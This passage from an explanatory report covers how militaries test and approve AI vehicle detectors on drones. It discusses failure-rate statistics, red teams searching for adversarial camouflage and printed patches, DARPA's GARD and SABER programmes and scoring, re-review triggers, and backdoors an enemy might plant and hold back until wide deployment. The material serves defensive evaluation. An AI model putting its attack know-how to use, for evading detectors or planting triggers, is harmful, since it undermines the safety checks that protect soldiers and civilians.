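The passes are rarely independent. If the army makes ten flights of 30 passes each, the passes on each flight may share the same light, weather and road. In the worst case, they all succeed or fail together, so the army has effectively run only ten trials. If all ten succeed, the upper bound on the failure rate is 26%.

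The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test, and in war the enemy chooses many of the conditions. Suppose the 300 passes cover 30 combinations of vehicle, lighting and camouflage, with ten passes for each. A detector that failed 26% of the time in one combination and never in the others would have an average failure rate below 1%. An enemy with a captured copy could find that combination and use it for every truck. If the enemy invents camouflage that the test didn't include, the failure rate could be anything up to 100%.

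A red team searches for failures instead of sampling them, so its results have to be read differently. If its best pattern hides a truck on 40 of 100 passes, that pattern's true success rate is probably between 30% and 50%. An enemy can do at least that well, and perhaps better. The 100 passes must be flown after the team has chosen its pattern, because a pattern picked as the best of 50 may owe some of its early success to luck.

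### GARD and SABER

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded two programmes on such attacks. The earlier one, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), was announced in 2019 and worked on defences against deceptive inputs. Its researchers released free testing tools. One of them, Armory, runs standard attacks against a model and its defences. Another is a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches.

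The current programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), aims to test complete vehicles under field conditions. DARPA started it because researchers had not demonstrated adversarial attacks in operational settings, which left the security risks of battlefield AI "largely unknown". Programme manager Nathaniel Bastian says in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work focused too much on the model. An attacker might instead target the surroundings, the sensors, the data links or the training pipeline.

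DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), sets out a 24-month plan with two exercises. In one, the red team tries to slow an autonomous ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the other, it tries to stop small rotary-wing drones from completing missions such as reconnaissance or strikes. Each exercise consists of four week-long experiments over nine months. The red team may use printed objects, hacking or electronic interference, but it has to affect the AI, so steering the vehicle directly would not count.

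According to the plan, the red team would receive no weights or passwords in advance. A few weeks later, DARPA told bidders in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that it would try four levels of access, from white-box to "hidden-box". Published research gives little idea of how much a captured copy of a model improves an attack in the field, and comparing the four levels would help fill that gap. An army that regularly loses drones should rely most on the white-box results.

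DARPA scores the red team with a single number:

$$\text{ARTE} = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

$P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled between 0 and 1, and each $\theta$ is a weight that reflects the importance of its term. The target is a 40% increase over the first experiment by the ninth month.

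The choice of weights can determine whether a real attack scores higher than doing nothing. With equal weights of 1/3, an attack that cuts performance to 40% of normal, with $T = 0.5$ and $C = 0.3$, scores 2.5. Doing nothing, which takes no time or money and leaves performance at 100%, scores 3. If $\theta_P$ is 0.8 and the other two weights are 0.1, the attack still scores 2.5 but doing nothing scores only 1.25. DARPA intends to set the weights to suit each exercise. A reviewer deciding whether to field a drone would learn more from $P$ and the number of trials behind it than from the combined score.

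DARPA does not appear to have published results from either exercise. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests, so some of the work may continue into 2028. SABER should eventually give reviewers a shared set of attack tools. It does not aim to develop defences, though DARPA says the red team will share what it learns with the defenders. Both exercises measure how well vehicles complete a mission, so an army would still need its own capture and expiry exercises.

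### When to review again

An approval should state which changes end it. Five are important enough to require a new review, although not always a full one.

| Change | What may no longer be true | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The model's accuracy, its resistance to known patterns and its freedom from backdoors | All tests of the model, plus checks on any new data source |
| Compression | Any result measured on the uncompressed model | All tests of the model, using the compressed files on the drone's computer |
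| New sensor | The way vehicles and patterns look to the model | Accuracy tests and evasion flights |
| New theatre | The match between the test images and the terrain, vehicles and weather | Accuracy tests on local images, and the estimate of how often drones will be lost |
| Known capture | The assumption that the enemy lacks the weights | Evasion tests, and the decision to keep using the version |

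Software that compares hashes would miss both a new theatre and a capture, because neither changes any file on the other drones, so somebody has to tell the reviewer about them. The example army loses drones too often for a full review each time. After each loss, the deciding official could consider where the drone fell and how well it protected its files, and call for new tests only when the enemy has probably recovered a readable copy.

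The reviewer should compare each new version with the last fully reviewed version as well as its predecessor, because small changes can add up. If each version disagrees with the previous one on 1% of test images, six updates could change the answers on up to 6% of them.

### Who reviews, and who sees the results

Developers know their system best, but they also want the army to accept it. Test agencies told GAO that, before about 2014, programme offices tried to avoid cybersecurity assessments, arguing that they had been given no cybersecurity requirements. A reviewer needs a separate budget, direct access to the drones, and a commander who will support a decision to reject the system.

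An independent reviewer can do little without enough qualified staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the Pentagon office that oversees operational tests. In May 2025 the defence secretary ordered the office to cut its workforce, and its authorised civilian posts fell from 89 to 30 within a month, then recovered to 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes it oversees dropped from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons. The reorganisation streamlined some processes, but GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The cyber assessment team shrank less than most, from ten posts before the cuts to nine in January 2026.

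Secrecy makes it harder to find that expertise. A list of patterns that defeat the detector would be very useful to an enemy, so the army has good reason to classify it. Taking part in SABER's exercises requires a SECRET clearance, and researchers need DARPA's approval before they publish. But outsiders have broken many published defences that their inventors thought were sound, and they can't test a defence that is kept secret from them.

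The army can publish its test methods and let outsiders attack a similar model trained on public images, while keeping its own model's weights, successful attack patterns and failure rates secret. GAO's 2018 report is a useful example for audits because it described serious failures without naming the weapons. The reviewer also needs protection, because a red team that holds the weights and a list of working attacks is an attractive target for enemy hackers.

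### Keeping up with monthly updates

The Pentagon's deadlines for updates can be much shorter than the time a thorough review takes. In January 2026 the defence secretary told officials to arrange for the latest models from AI companies to be deployable within 30 days of public release, but security authorisations routinely take three to six months, according to Courtney. Older weapons have the same problem. Officials from one programme told GAO that they were supposed to install security patches within 21 days, but that testing a patch fully could take months. On the example army's schedule, a three-month review would leave three versions of the detector waiting at once, and each would be three months out of date when it entered service.

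Courtney proposes matching the length of the review to the risk. Office software would go through automated checks in 72 hours. Models that support a mission, such as aids for intelligence analysts, would get a 15-day review if another armed service had already certified them. Autonomous weapons and targeting systems would need the full process. Sorting systems into these categories could be hard. The example detector is an analyst's aid when an operator is watching a road, but arguably part of a targeting system when artillery crews fire at what it marks.

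The army can also save time by testing the drone separately from the model. Secure boot, update checks, the clock and the logs stay the same when only the weights change. The reviewer can test them thoroughly once, then again after any change to the hardware or software, and perhaps hold a capture exercise twice a year. Each new model would still need its own tests for accuracy, backdoors and evasion. Many of these can run automatically overnight, including tests with every pattern that fooled an earlier version. The red team could then spend a week looking for new patterns that fool the model, before a few days of test flights. With one version always in reserve, this work would not delay the next release.

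Sometimes a unit will need a new model within days, for example because the enemy has repainted its trucks. A shorter review may then be reasonable if the approval is also narrower. While the remaining tests continue, the army might allow the model on 40 drones for two weeks and use it only to mark vehicles for an operator. This trial could reveal common faults, but it would probably not reveal a backdoor, because an enemy who had planted one would have good reason not to trigger it until all 400 drones carried the model.
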